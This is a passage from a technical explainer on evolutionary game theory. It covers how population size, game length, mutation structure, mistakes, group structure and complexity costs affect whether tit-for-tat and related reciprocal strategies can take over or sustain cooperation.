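The table of minimum lengths assumes that selection is so weak that N times w stays well below 1, so w has to shrink as N grows. Under that assumption, the table suggests that a larger population is always better for TFT. Nowak and colleagues also report that when w stays the same, Nρ, the fixation probability relative to the neutral benchmark, first rises and then falls as N grows, so populations of intermediate size are best for starting cooperation.

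The exact formula shows this for the donation game with average payoffs per round and b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.9 and w = 0.1.

| Population size (N) | TFT players needed before TFT is ahead | Fixation probability (ρ) | Nρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Never ahead | 0.489 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.335 | 1.004 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.118 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 7 | 0.028 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 57 | 0.0052 | 5.2 |
| 5,000 | 279 | 0.00056 | 2.8 |
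| 10,000 | 557 | 0.00008 | 0.81 |

TFT's advantage over a neutral mutant is greatest in a population of roughly 1,000, and selection starts to disfavor TFT at some size above 9,000. An AllC mutant has no such advantage at any population size. In the population of 100, TFT takes over about 3 times in 100, compared with about 3 times in a million for AllC in the earlier calculation.

In tiny populations, a reciprocator's help goes to a competitor. TFT always earns less than AllD when the two meet, so when N is 2 and AllD is its only competitor, TFT has the lower fitness however long the game lasts. *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (2025) finds more generally that, under weak selection and in a small enough population, a strategy beats the neutral benchmark if it outscores its opponent when the two meet.

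Helping can hurt the helper in this way even when the helper gives up no payoff. Taylor and colleagues consider two types, one that gives every partner 3 units of payoff and one that gives 1. Both types earn the same against any given opponent, so the replicator equation predicts no change. But in a finite population, a generous individual has the same handicap as an AllC player, because it has one fewer generous partner to meet than the other type does. If fitness equals payoff, a single generous mutant is half as likely to take over as a neutral mutant.

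For TFT, this handicap matters less as the population grows. In the donation game at δ = 0.9, the weak-selection condition simplifies to 1.5N > 4.2. The left side, which represents the benefit of meeting other TFT players, grows with N, while the right side, which contains the handicap, stays the same. The condition holds for N ≥ 3.

In large populations, a single TFT player is unlikely to take over because TFT must spread to many players before it earns more than AllD. It needs about one eighteenth of the population, which means 7 players out of 100 but 557 out of 10,000. In both cases, the first TFT player's fitness is about 1 per cent below that of the defectors. This disadvantage hardly affects the first few steps, where chance matters more than selection, but it adds up over several hundred steps. The largest product in the fixation formula is about 1.04 when N is 100 and about 22 when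 N is 10,000.

This also explains what happens to the one-third law when selection is stronger. According to Ohtsuki and colleagues, if w stays small but N times w grows, the highest barrier at which selection favours a takeover falls from one third towards zero, the value given by the replicator equation. The law therefore describes the most favourable case for a newcomer, and even a barrier below one third can be too high if the population is too large for the strength of selection. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* likewise notes that the law requires taking the limit of weak selection before the limit of large population size.

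Taylor and colleagues give an example in which payoffs alone determine fitness (w = 1). A newcomer earns 2.9 against its own kind and 1.8 against residents, while residents earn 2.2 against the newcomer and 2 against each other. With TFT as the newcomer and AllD as the resident, a repeated prisoner's dilemma with T = 3, R = 2.9, P = 2, S = 1 and δ = 0.8 gives these average payoffs. The barrier is 2/9, which is below one third, but selection favours the takeover only in populations of 10 to 76 individuals.

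A higher δ lowers the minimum population size at which selection favours TFT and raises the maximum. In the donation game with w = 0.1, selection favours TFT in populations of 11 to about 275 individuals at δ = 0.7, and of 3 to about 9,000 at δ = 0.9.

The effect is larger still if fitness depends on total payoffs, as in the model of Nowak and colleagues. *Transforming the Dilemma* (Taylor and Nowak, 2007) gives the total for two TFT players as R/(1 − δ), which grows without limit as δ approaches 1, provided R is positive. In the donation game, AllD gains only b from each TFT player, however long the game lasts. In any given population, a sufficiently high δ therefore makes two TFT players almost certain to take over, so the outcome for a single TFT player depends on whether it reproduces before it dies. Under weak selection, the chance that it does is close to one half.

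### Stability in a population of size N

If a single mutant can take over an evolutionarily stable population with the help of selection, the usual definition of an ESS promises too much. Nowak and colleagues propose a version for finite populations, ESS_N. A resident strategy is ESS_N if it passes two tests against every mutant: the lone mutant has a lower fitness than the residents, and its fixation probability is below 1/N. Numbering the mutant 1 and the resident 2, as before, the first test is

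a₁₂(N − 1) < a₂₁ + a₂₂(N − 2)

and the second, for weak selection, is the earlier takeover condition with the inequality reversed.

Their example has two strategies, A and B, that are both ESS in the usual sense. A earns 20 against A and 0 against B, while B earns 17 against A and 1 against B. With these payoffs, only B is ESS_N in populations of 2 to 12, both are from 13 to 52, and only A is from 53 upwards. Two A players earn far more than two B players, but B earns more than A when they meet. These mixed meetings decide the outcome in a small population, whereas in a large one the outcome depends on the barrier of one quarter, which is below one third.

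TFT and AllD follow the same pattern. With b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.7 and weak selection, only AllD passes the tests against the other strategy in populations of 2 or 3. Both pass in populations of 4 to 9, and only TFT passes in populations of 10 or more. Raising δ to 0.9 removes the range where both pass, so only AllD passes when N is 2 and only TFT passes when N is 3 or more.

In a second example from Nowak and colleagues, B earns more than A in every mixture of an infinite population. Yet only A is ESS_N in populations of up to 17, both strategies are ESS_N from 18 to 21, and only B is from 22 upwards. In small populations, therefore, being an ESS in the usual sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for selection to protect a strategy. In large populations it is necessary but not sufficient.

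### How far the result carries

The one-third law holds in the Moran process, and also when whole generations are replaced at once or when individuals copy one another after comparing payoffs. According to *Universality of weak selection* (2010), Sabin Lessard and Véronique Ladret extended it to a very large class of models from population genetics.

The law depends on how payoffs translate into success. *Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics* (2018) shows that the inequality reverses if the game's leading effect on success has the opposite sign, and that if this effect is zero, finer details decide the outcome. The law also assumes a constant population size. In simulations of growing populations, *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016) found that stronger selection could raise a mutant's chances even when the barrier was one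 third or higher.

The calculation for TFT and AllD leaves out mistakes, which reduce what TFT players earn from each other. Suppose mistakes halved these earnings and left the other payoffs unchanged. At δ = 0.9, the barrier would rise from 0.056 to 0.125, still well below one third. At δ = 0.7, it would rise from 0.21 to 0.75, and selection would no longer favour TFT. Reciprocity is therefore much more sensitive to mistakes when the game is fairly short.

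Most TFT mutants disappear even when selection favours a takeover, because ρ only has to exceed 1/N. At the best size in the table, a population of 1,000, about 192 out of 193 mutants disappear. Cooperation becomes established only if TFT mutants keep arising, so the time it takes depends on the mutation rate as well as on ρ.

The calculation also includes only two strategies. If AllC can arise, TFT is no longer an ESS_N at any population size, because an AllC mutant takes over with a probability of exactly 1/N. Once AllC has taken over, AllD can invade.

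## How much cooperation lasts when a few strategies keep mutating into one another?

No strategy takes over permanently as long as new mutants keep arising. The long-run level of cooperation therefore depends on the fraction of time the population spends playing each of AllD, TFT and AllC. Researchers usually calculate these fractions by assuming that mutations are very rare.

### From single takeovers to shares of time

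Under the rare-mutation assumption, called the rare-mutation limit, each mutant strategy takes over or dies out before the next one appears. Everyone in the population therefore uses the same strategy almost all the time, and the population occasionally switches from one strategy to another.

With three strategies, a mutant in a uniform population is equally likely to use either of the other two. The chance that the next mutant turns an AllD population into a TFT population is therefore half the fixation probability of TFT in AllD. The chances of all such changes define a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present state. The chain's stationary distribution gives the share of time that the population spends in each state in the long run, wherever it started. The mutation rate doesn't affect these shares, because halving it doubles every waiting time.

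With two strategies, the shares of time are proportional to the fixation probabilities. Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues (2006), in *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations with strong selection and weak mutation*, show that the ratio of the two shares also equals the product of the fitness ratios at all N − 1 stages of a takeover. In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.9, w = 0.1 and N = 100, this product is about 3,000 in favour of TFT over AllD, so the population is all TFT 99.97 per cent of the time. Each stage counts once in the product, so under weak selection in a large population, the strategy with the larger long-run share is the one whose invasion barrier is below one half, not one third. Under stronger selection, Fudenberg and colleagues find that the risk-dominant strategy can have the smaller share, even if it also earns the higher payoff against itself.

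AllC changes this picture completely. These are the fixation probabilities in the same example:

| Resident | Mutant | Fixation probability (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| AllD | TFT | 0.028 |
| AllD | AllC | 0.000003 |
| TFT | AllC | 0.01 |
| TFT | AllD | 0.000009 |
| AllC | AllD | 0.088 |
| AllC | TFT | 0.01 |

If time is measured by the number of mutants that appear, an AllD population lasts for about 73 mutants, half of them TFT, before one takes over. A TFT population lasts for about 200, and AllC almost always replaces it. An AllC population lasts for only about 20, and AllD replaces it nine times out of ten, with TFT replacing it otherwise. TFT and AllC therefore each take over about 1.1 times for every time AllD does. One cycle takes about 73 + 223 + 23 mutants, so AllD holds the population 23 per cent of the time, TFT 70 per cent and AllC 7 per cent. Although AllC rarely holds the population,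 its presence raises AllD's share of the time from 0.03 to 23 per cent.

The method needs mutations to be very rare. In the Moran process, a neutral mutant that takes over does so in N(N − 1) steps on average, or 9,900 steps when N is 100, so the chance of a mutation at each birth must be well below one in 10,000. Fudenberg and Imhof (2008) cover a broad class of imitation models that have a unique long-run distribution as mutation becomes rare. But the assumption is partly for convenience. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) describes it as a way to save computing time and, as its title indicates, links mutation itself to more cooperation.

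### How the shares depend on N and δ

An AllC mutant's chance of replacing TFT is 1/N whatever the value of δ. If AllD then replaces AllC quickly, the time spent in TFT relative to AllD is roughly Nρ for TFT in AllD, the quantity that showed whether selection favours a single takeover. With the other values unchanged, the three-state calculation gives these shares:

| Population size (N) | Time in AllD | Time in TFT | Time in AllC |
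|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 40% | 22% |
| 100 | 23% | 70% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 83% | 1% |
| 5,000 | 26% | 74% | under 1% |
| 10,000 | 55% | 45% | under 1% |

If payoffs made no difference, the population would spend a third of its time in each of the three states. Two of these states are fully cooperative, so the neutral level of cooperation is 67 per cent. Compared with this level, selection reduces cooperation when N is 10, raises it to 84 per cent when N is 1,000, and reduces it to 45 per cent when N is 10,000.

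Raising δ increases cooperation, but the effect shrinks as δ rises. The population of 100 plays AllD 79 per cent of the time at δ = 0.5, 40 per cent at 0.7, 23 per cent at 0.9 and 19 per cent at 0.99. Longer games make it easier for TFT to replace AllD, but they don't stop AllC from drifting into a TFT population, where everyone cooperates anyway, or protect AllC from AllD.

In very large populations, increasing δ continues to make a difference at much higher values. When N is 10,000, TFT needs 557 players to get ahead at δ = 0.9 but only two as δ approaches 1, and its share of the time rises from 45 per cent to about 97 per cent. In this limit, the fixation probability of TFT in AllD falls as 1/√N, while that of AllC in TFT falls faster, as 1/N. A larger population therefore favours TFT if the games are also long enough.

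### What happens when reciprocity has a cost

TFT players must observe and remember what their partner did, whereas AllC and AllD players need no information. *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) studies the three strategies in finite populations and subtracts a small complexity cost from TFT's payoff to account for this. AllC then earns more than TFT in a population of TFT players, so TFT is no longer a Nash equilibrium. AllD is the only strict equilibrium, meaning that any single player who switches away from it earns less.

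Imhof and colleagues found that the population cycles from AllD to TFT to AllC and back to AllD, and that its time average can be concentrated entirely on TFT. An analysis of stability would predict defection, because AllD is a strict equilibrium and resists small disturbances. But the population doesn't necessarily stay longest at a strict equilibrium. The share of time it spends in each state depends on how easily it leaves that state compared with the others.

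The effect of the cost depends on its size and is greater in larger populations. Suppose TFT has a cost of 0.1 per round in the running example, which is 5 per cent of what two TFT players earn from cooperation. When N is 100, this cost raises the fixation probability of AllC in TFT from 0.010 to 0.015 and lowers that of TFT in AllD from 0.028 to 0.022. The population still plays TFT 55 per cent of the time. When N is 1,000, the same cost increases AllD's share from 16 per cent to about 83 per cent. Without a cost, AllC's chance of replacing TFT keeps falling as the population grows, but with a cost of 0.1 it levels off at about 0.009.

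TFT can therefore dominate in the long run if mutations are rare, games are long, and the cost is too small to have much effect at the given population size. These conditions depend on one another, so no single threshold for N or δ applies to every case. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (Bladon, Galla and McKane, 2010) reports that Imhof and colleagues simulated ten-round games with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.1.

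### Cycles from chance and cycles from mutation

When mutations are more common, all three strategies can be present at once, and their shares may rise and fall fairly regularly. Two quite different mechanisms can produce this pattern.

Bladon and colleagues start from the replicator-mutator equation, which adds a constant flow of mutants to the replicator equation. For some mutation rates and costs, the strategies' shares of an infinite population spiral towards a fixed mixture and stay there. In a finite population, random births and deaths keep pushing the shares away from that mixture, and the shares spiral back each time. This produces a quasi-cycle, an oscillation that would die out without the random disturbances. The oscillation shrinks as the population size N grows, because the disturbances become smaller relative to the population.

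Other cycles persist in an infinite population. In *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2014) examined AllD, AllC and a costly TFT in games so long that the first round hardly matters. Without mutation, AllD takes over and cooperation disappears. A general theorem also rules out limit cycles (isolated cycles that nearby populations can approach) in any replicator equation with three strategies.

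Toupo and colleagues found that cycles can arise when just one strategy mutates into one other, whichever of the six possible pairings it is. The cycle always runs from AllD to TFT to AllC and back, but it occurs only for certain combinations of cost and mutation rate. If TFT mutates into AllC, for instance, AllD wins from almost every starting point when the cost and the mutation rate are too high. With other combinations, some starting points lead to a cycle or to a steady mixture with substantial cooperation, while others still lead to AllD.

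In the rare-mutation limit, by contrast, the population jumps from one uniform state to another at random intervals. A population reported to "cycle" between cooperation and defection may therefore be undergoing a series of chance takeovers, noisily approaching a mixture, or oscillating regularly in a way that would continue without noise.

### Which strategies can arise, and from which others

The usual set of three strategies is biased. It includes TFT, which reacts to the partner's last move, but leaves out other rules that also do so, such as doing the opposite of what the partner did. García and Traulsen argue that a model should include every strategy of the same complexity and let evolution determine which ones matter.

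A 2025 comparison gives long-run cooperation for three strategy sets, varying δ with N fixed at 20 and N with δ fixed at 0.9. The payoffs were T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and the selection strength was 1. For AllC, AllD and TFT, the rare-mutation formula shows the population spending more of its time in cooperative states as δ rises: about 4 per cent at δ = 0.5, 49 per cent at 0.7, 76 per cent at 0.9 and 82 per cent at 0.99. As N grows, cooperation rises and then falls, from about 72 per cent when N is 10 to 83 per cent when N is 100 and 50 per cent when N is 1,000. The peak comes at a smaller population than in the running example because selection is stronger.

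García and Traulsen found that the three-strategy set overstates cooperation. Including all strategies that respond to the partner's last move has an effect they call modest but noticeable, and reciprocity still evolves. Some added strategies look pointless but are common. For example, one that cooperates once and then always defects can be about as frequent as AllD. Such strategies matter most when selection isn't very strong. Under very strong selection, TFT and AllD are again the most abundant.

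It also matters which strategy each mutant comes from. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) dropped the assumption that every strategy is equally likely to mutate into every other. They described eight strategies by three binary digits: the first move, the response to cooperation and the response to defection. With 0 for cooperation and 1 for defection, AllC is 000, TFT is 001 and AllD is 111. Only AllC and TFT cooperate in every round with their own kind. If payoffs made no difference, a population would therefore spend a quarter of its time in fully cooperative states, compared with two thirds for the usual set of AllC, TFT and AllD.

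When all mutations were equally likely, TFT was the most common strategy over a wide range of selection strengths, and AllD led only under very strong selection. García and Traulsen then allowed each mutation to change only one digit of a strategy. AllD overtook TFT at a much lower selection strength, and the population spent less time in cooperative states. AllD and TFT differ in two digits, so AllD could no longer mutate directly into TFT. The population had to pass through another strategy first, such as one that defects in the first round and then copies its partner. TFT and AllC differ in only one digit, so the mutation from TFT to AllC, which undermines TFT, was still possible.

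This result is consistent with the claim that the mutation rate doesn't matter in the rare-mutation limit. Only the overall rate cancels out; the relative rates still matter, because a strategy that arises more often gets more chances to take over. With two strategies, a large enough mutation bias toward the less common one always reverses the long-run outcome. In the population of 100 described earlier, mutations from TFT to AllD would have to be about 3,000 times as common as mutations in the other direction for AllD to match TFT. Fudenberg and colleagues show that payoffs outweigh any fixed mutation bias once the population is large enough.

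Single-digit mutation is only one plausible scheme. When García and Traulsen swapped the codes of two strategies, the most common strategy under strong selection became one that defects once and then always cooperates. The way mutations arise, which the repeated game doesn't specify, can therefore matter as much to the prediction as the payoffs.

### Mistakes and win-stay, lose-shift

All these calculations assume that players never make mistakes. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, who found a long-run average centred on TFT, got the opposite result after adding mistakes. Their *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (2007) studies infinitely repeated games in which players occasionally choose the wrong move. With AllC, AllD and TFT available and mutations rare, the population spends nearly all its time in AllD as N becomes large.

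The step from TFT to AllC explains the change. Because TFT players retaliate after mistakes, two of them average only (b − c)/2 per round in an endless game. An AllC mutant ignores the mistakes and earns almost b − c from its TFT partners. This gives it a clear advantage, so its chance of taking over doesn't shrink towards zero as N grows. TFT's chance of replacing AllD does, because mistakes leave the first TFT player slightly behind. Even without a complexity cost, the population therefore leaves TFT quickly and returns to it slowly.

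The effect is already large in a population of 100. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) studied the three strategies together with one that plays the opposite of the partner's last move. In their example, TFT took over an AllD population with probability 0.013, above the neutral benchmark of 0.01. But AllD still held the population 61.9 per cent of the time, and it remained the most common strategy under both weak and strong selection.

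A different strategy, win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), can make cooperation last despite mistakes. It repeats its last move if that move earned T or R and changes it if it earned P or S. If one of two WSLS players defects by accident, both defect in the next round, the victim because it earned S and the other because it earned T. Both then earn P, so both switch back to cooperation. WSLS also keeps AllC out, because a WSLS player that defects by accident against AllC meets no retaliation, so it goes on defecting and earning T.

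WSLS is vulnerable to AllD because it cooperates with it every second round. In an infinitely repeated game, AllD averages b/2 against WSLS, and WSLS averages −c/2 against AllD. Imhof and colleagues show that in large populations under weak selection, WSLS prevails over AllD if b is more than 3c. Stronger selection raises the threshold to as much as about 3.6c. Adding AllC makes no difference under weak selection, but adding TFT lowers the threshold to 2c at any selection strength. Because TFT breaks up AllD populations, WSLS only has to resist AllD once it is established, which requires b − c to exceed b/2. TFT thus makes cooperation easier to reach, even though it almost never makes up most of the population for long.

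The change at the threshold is abrupt. With N = 10,000 and c = 1, AllD prevails 92 per cent of the time and WSLS 6 per cent when b = 2, but WSLS prevails 97 per cent of the time when b = 2.5. Forgiving versions of TFT can help cooperation at lower benefits. At b = 1.5, a version that forgives one defection in ten prevails 63 per cent of the time, but one that forgives half prevails less than 1 per cent of the time, with AllD at 98 per cent.

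WSLS also needs longer games than TFT. With a finite expected length and no mistakes, AllD exploits WSLS in rounds 1, 3, 5 and so on, for an average of b/(1 + δ) per round. WSLS does better among its own kind if

δ > c/(b − c)

For b = 3 and c = 1, this threshold is one half, compared with one third for TFT. If b is 2 or less, no δ below 1 is high enough. Simulations in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* used δ = 0.96, or 25 expected rounds, and produced much the same behaviour as infinitely repeated games. When players moved simultaneously, the strategies resembled WSLS. The results held for games of at least ten rounds, or δ of at least about 0.9, but cooperation was unlikely in shorter games.

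Baek and colleagues tested WSLS among all 16 deterministic memory-one strategies, which respond to both players' last moves without randomizing. Cooperating takes c from a player and gives b to the partner. When c was small relative to b, WSLS was the most common strategy, at 26.0 per cent against AllD's 10.9 per cent. When c was large relative to b, AllD was the most common at 26.6 per cent, and WSLS fell to 7.8 per cent. AllD overtook WSLS when c was about half of b.

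They also allowed strategies to cooperate with any probability. This made the number of possible strategies infinite, so they used a method from Imhof and Nowak in which random mutants enter a uniform population one at a time, and each takes over with a probability equal to its fixation probability. Randomizing helped strategies that depend only on the partner's last move, because it allowed forgiving versions of TFT to arise. It didn't help memory-one strategies at low costs, where WSLS already worked best, but it could help at high costs. The mutation scheme matters here, as it does in the model with binary codes. Imhof and Nowak found that cooperation is less common when mutants resemble their parents than when they can be any strategy.

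### Dividing a population into groups

Large populations favour cooperative memory-one strategies if the benefit of cooperation is high, while small populations favour strategies that never earn less than their partner. One of these is AllD (always defect), which benefits because a partner in a small population is also a competitor. The relevant population may be smaller than it looks, because people mostly deal with members of their own community.

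Murase, Hilbe and Baek (2022), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, compared a population divided into equal groups with a well-mixed population of the same total size. In the divided population, individuals played infinitely repeated games only within their group and usually imitated other group members. Occasionally they imitated someone from another group, and very rarely they tried a new strategy at random.

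Dividing the population into groups had two opposing effects. Members of cooperative groups earned more, so outsiders were more likely to copy them. But each group was small, which favoured AllD and similar strategies and made it harder for a cooperative group to form. Murase and colleagues found that division increased cooperation when the benefit of cooperating was small and reduced it when the benefit was large. When the benefit is small, even a large well-mixed population cooperates little, so dividing it can't reduce cooperation much. Strategies such as WSLS already do well in an undivided population if the benefit is large, and division removes the advantage of size. The pattern was the same when individuals tried new strategies about as often as they copied outsiders, so that groups could differ in strategy at the same time.

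## Why does cooperation keep collapsing when any strategy can arise?

With only AllC, AllD and TFT, cooperation ends when AllC drifts into a TFT population and AllD then invades. García and van Veelen proved that when any strategy can arise and δ is high enough, no cooperative strategy avoids this weakness, because a suitable pair of mutants can undo any equilibrium. This includes equilibria in which everyone defects, so cooperation also keeps coming back.

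### Strategies as small machines

Modellers represent strategies as finite automata so that any strategy can arise. An automaton is a list of states, each of which specifies a move and the state that follows each possible move by the partner. AllC and AllD need only one state. TFT needs two, one for cooperating and one for defecting, and the partner's last move determines which comes next. Grim trigger has the same two states but never leaves the defecting state once it enters it.

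Earlier simulations restricted the automata or stopped too soon. García and van Veelen describe a 1993 study by David Fogel that limited each automaton to eight states and ran for no more than 1,000 generations. Cooperation emerged from a population of defectors, but the runs were too short to show whether it would later collapse.

García and van Veelen set no limit on the number of states an automaton can have, so automata can approximate any deterministic strategy as closely as one likes. For example, a large enough automaton can match a given strategy for the first thousand rounds, and when δ is below 1, later rounds hardly affect the average payoff. A mutation adds a state, deletes one, changes the move in a state or changes which state comes next. A series of such mutations can turn any automaton into any other.

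Many of these mutations have no immediate effect. Suppose an AllD automaton gains a second state that it never enters. A later mutation may change the move in that state to cooperation, and another may make the automaton enter it after a partner cooperates. In a population of defectors, the automaton still defects in every round and earns the same as everyone else. But once a partner cooperates, it will respond by cooperating, which AllD would not do.

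### One path down and one path up

*In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) proved that when δ is large enough, every equilibrium has a neutral mutant that can drift in and give a second mutant an advantage. In a cooperative equilibrium, the threat of punishment deters defection, but since nobody defects, nobody has to punish. A mutant that does not punish defection therefore earns as much as the residents. If it becomes common, defectors can invade.

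The path from TFT through AllC to AllD works this way. TFT and AllC players earn b − c from each other. A rare AllD player averages b against AllC and (1 − δ)b against TFT, so it earns more than the residents if AllC's share of the population is above

1 − c/(δb)

With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, AllC has to drift to 63 per cent of the population before AllD can invade.

The path from defection to cooperation starts with suspicious TFT, which is neutral among AllD players because they never give it a cooperative move to copy. Once suspicious TFT has spread by drift, TFT can invade if δ is high enough. TFT loses c by cooperating first and gains b if there is a second round, when its suspicious TFT partner copies that move. The two take turns cooperating, so TFT averages (δb − c)/(1 + δ), while suspicious TFT players earn nothing from each other. Even if the whole population plays suspicious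 TFT, TFT therefore has an advantage only when δ is above c/b, so that the expected benefit from the second round exceeds the cost of the first move.

Above the threshold, suspicious TFT must still be common enough to make up for TFT's losses against the remaining AllD players. For b = 3 and c = 1, these are the shares that each neutral mutant must reach:

| δ | AllC share that lets AllD invade TFT | Suspicious TFT share that lets TFT invade AllD |
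|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 17% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 56% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 66% | 1% |

A higher δ helps cooperation in both columns. The share needed for the path up falls towards zero, so defection can become very easy to leave in long games. The share needed for the path down rises but never exceeds 1 − c/b, or two thirds in this example, so TFT remains vulnerable however long the game lasts.

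Other second mutants can open the path up. García and van Veelen give the example of a version of TFT that cooperates in the first two rounds before it starts copying. It needs the same minimum δ, but like tit-for-two-tats it earns more from suspicious TFT than TFT does, because it doesn't punish the opening defection. It can't take over completely. At δ = 0.9, the unpunished defection gives suspicious TFT an average of 2.1 against the newcomers, more than the 2 they earn from each other. The population settles at about 94 per cent newcomers and 6 per cent suspicious TFT.

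García and van Veelen argue that the result holds for any kind of machine that can play the game, so better memory or more computing power wouldn't stop the cycles. They expect the level of cooperation to depend more on which mutants arise and how often.

### How population size affects drift

García and van Veelen also used simulations to test how often populations take these paths. The payoffs were T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, δ was 0.75, and each individual had a 1 in 10,000 chance of mutating per generation. Because mutants appeared constantly and most soon vanished, the researchers counted a population as using a single strategy if at least 90 per cent of its members did. They also used an algorithm that finds the best reply to any automaton, which shows whether a strategy is a Nash equilibrium.

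Large populations spent almost all their time at Nash equilibria but kept moving from one to another. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80 per cent of these moves in populations above 500, and up to 100 per cent in populations of 1,000.

Population size has this effect because a large population blocks direct invasions but not neutral drift. A direct invader has to spread against selection until it passes its invasion barrier, which is extremely unlikely when N is large. If each newborn mutates with probability u, a population of N produces Nu mutants per generation, and a neutral mutant takes over with probability 1/N. If all mutants were neutral, there would therefore be u takeovers per generation at any population size. Once a neutral mutant has taken over, a second mutant that can then invade has an advantage from the start, and a larger population produces such mutants more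 often.

A larger population does slow each neutral takeover. In the Moran process, a neutral mutant that takes over a population of N individuals needs N − 1 generations on average, where a generation is N births. Other mutants may arrive in the meantime. In the simulations with 1,024 individuals, a new mutant appeared about every ten generations, so more than a hundred could arrive during one neutral takeover.

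These interruptions can protect cooperation. If AllD enters a TFT population while AllC is still below the critical share, AllD eventually dies out. Until then, it lowers the payoffs of AllC players more than those of TFT players, so AllC also becomes rarer, which undoes some of the drift that would have let a later invasion succeed.

### A little assortment

The theorem doesn't give the share of time a population spends cooperating. To study this, van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012) let any finite automaton arise as a mutant in *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*. The population oscillated endlessly between cooperation and defection, and defection was substantially more frequent. This result is less favourable to cooperation than the calculation with AllC, AllD and TFT, in which a population of 1,000 cooperated 84 per cent of the time at δ = 0.9.

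Cooperation reached high levels when Van Veelen and colleagues added a small amount of assortment, so that individuals met their own type more often than by chance. An individual meets a copy of itself through assortment with probability r, and otherwise meets a random member of the population.

Assortment makes it much easier for a population to move from defection to cooperation. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, TFT can invade AllD once r is above 1/21, the condition found earlier for a cluster of reciprocators. Suspicious TFT then doesn't have to spread first, and AllD is no longer an equilibrium. In a single-round game, cooperators would need r above c/b, or one third.

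Assortment also makes cooperation harder to undermine, because a few AllD mutants now meet each other in some of their games. Without assortment, AllD can invade a TFT population once AllC players make up 63 per cent of it. That threshold rises to 71 per cent at r = 0.1, 81 per cent at r = 0.2 and 95 per cent at r = 0.3. If r is above one third, AllD can't invade even a population made up entirely of AllC players. Repetition and assortment complement each other, since a small r is enough to start cooperation only if games are long.

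However, *Scientists develop new theoretical model on the evolution of cooperation* (2012), a Max Planck Society press release about the study, reports that too much repetition can reduce cooperation when assortment is already high. It attributes this to reciprocity, which can protect uncooperative behaviour as well as cooperation.

For example, suppose residents cooperate in odd rounds, defect in even rounds, and defect forever once a partner breaks the pattern. With r = 0.4 and δ = 0.9, they average 1.05 per round. AllC mutants average 2 with each other but −0.7 with residents, who punish them for cooperating in the second round. Their overall average is 0.38, well below the residents' 1.05, so they die out and the population keeps cooperating only half the time. In a single-round game with the same r, a cooperator among defectors averages 0.2 while the defectors earn nothing, so cooperation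 spreads.

### When complicated strategies cost more

The neutral mutants on the path to cooperation often need extra states, and maintaining these might lower a strategy's payoff. *In and out of Equilibrium II* (van Veelen and Garcia, 2012), a working paper later published in *Games and Economic Behavior*, subtracts a cost k for every state from a strategy's average payoff. TFT is then no longer an equilibrium, as in the three-strategy model with a complexity cost. TFT players never use their defecting state among themselves, so AllC does better against them by not having one.

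A stable cooperative strategy must therefore use all its states when it plays against itself, so it can't keep a separate state for punishing defectors. Van Veelen and Garcia prove that it must also start by defecting. If it started by cooperating, two players who followed it would enter the worst state for the partner right after a round of cooperation. A partner could then gain by defecting in that round, which would save c and could not lead to a worse state. The strategy can avoid this only if its first state is the worst one, since no round comes before it. That state must be a defecting one, because a partner's prospects improve only after a round of defection.

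The simplest such strategy has two states. It defects in the first round and cooperates from the second round on, but if its partner defects after the first round, it returns to its first state. A defection thus saves the partner c and leads to a round of mutual defection, which costs the partner b − c if there is another round. Defecting doesn't pay if

δ(b − c) > c, which means δ > c/(b − c)

For b = 3 and c = 1, δ must be above one half. Win-stay, lose-shift has the same threshold because it also responds to a defection with one round of mutual defection. At δ = 0.9, two players with the new strategy average 1.8 per round, compared with 2 for steady cooperation.

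If b is no more than 2c, one round of punishment is never enough. More opening defections make the punishment longer and allow cooperation at a lower δ. With n opening defections, the condition is

(b − c)(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ) > c

For b = 3 and c = 1, the minimum δ for stable cooperation is 0.50 with one opening defection, 0.37 with two and 0.34 with three. The minimum approaches c/b as the number of opening defections grows but never falls below it, so no cooperative strategy is stable when δ is below c/b. Long openings also take up much of a short game. At δ = 0.4, a pair with two opening defections earns only 16 per cent of the payoff from steady cooperation.

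AllD, by contrast, is an ESS for every δ when states are costly. It also has a uniform invasion barrier, meaning that there is a single share of the population below which no mutant of any kind can spread. Van Veelen and Garcia's lower bound for this share, evaluated for a two-state strategy such as TFT, is

x* + k/(δ(b − c))

where x* is TFT's barrier against AllD without complexity costs. At δ = 0.9 and k = 0.01, no mutant can spread below about 6.1 per cent. No other strategy has a uniform barrier. The stable cooperative strategies remain open to indirect invasion, because a mutant can stop punishing without changing its number of states.

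These results suggest that a population should end up defecting permanently, however small k is. But in the simulations, populations kept leaving AllD when costs were small, and cooperation approached its cost-free level as k fell towards zero. This happened because Suspicious TFT, which is at a slight disadvantage to AllD because it has one more state, can still drift in if that disadvantage is small enough.

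Whether the cost is small enough depends on the size of the population. With the cost fixed at k = 0.01 and a selection strength of 0.1, suspicious TFT takes over an AllD population of 100 about 95 per cent as often as a neutral mutant would. The figure falls to 54 per cent in a population of 1,000 and to under 0.02 per cent in a population of 10,000, where this route out of AllD is practically closed.

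Van Veelen and Garcia report that large populations are bad for cooperation when complexity is costly. In games without an end, a cost of 0.1 per state reduced cooperation almost to zero, even though that cost was only 5 per cent of the gain from mutual cooperation.

### Letting players leave

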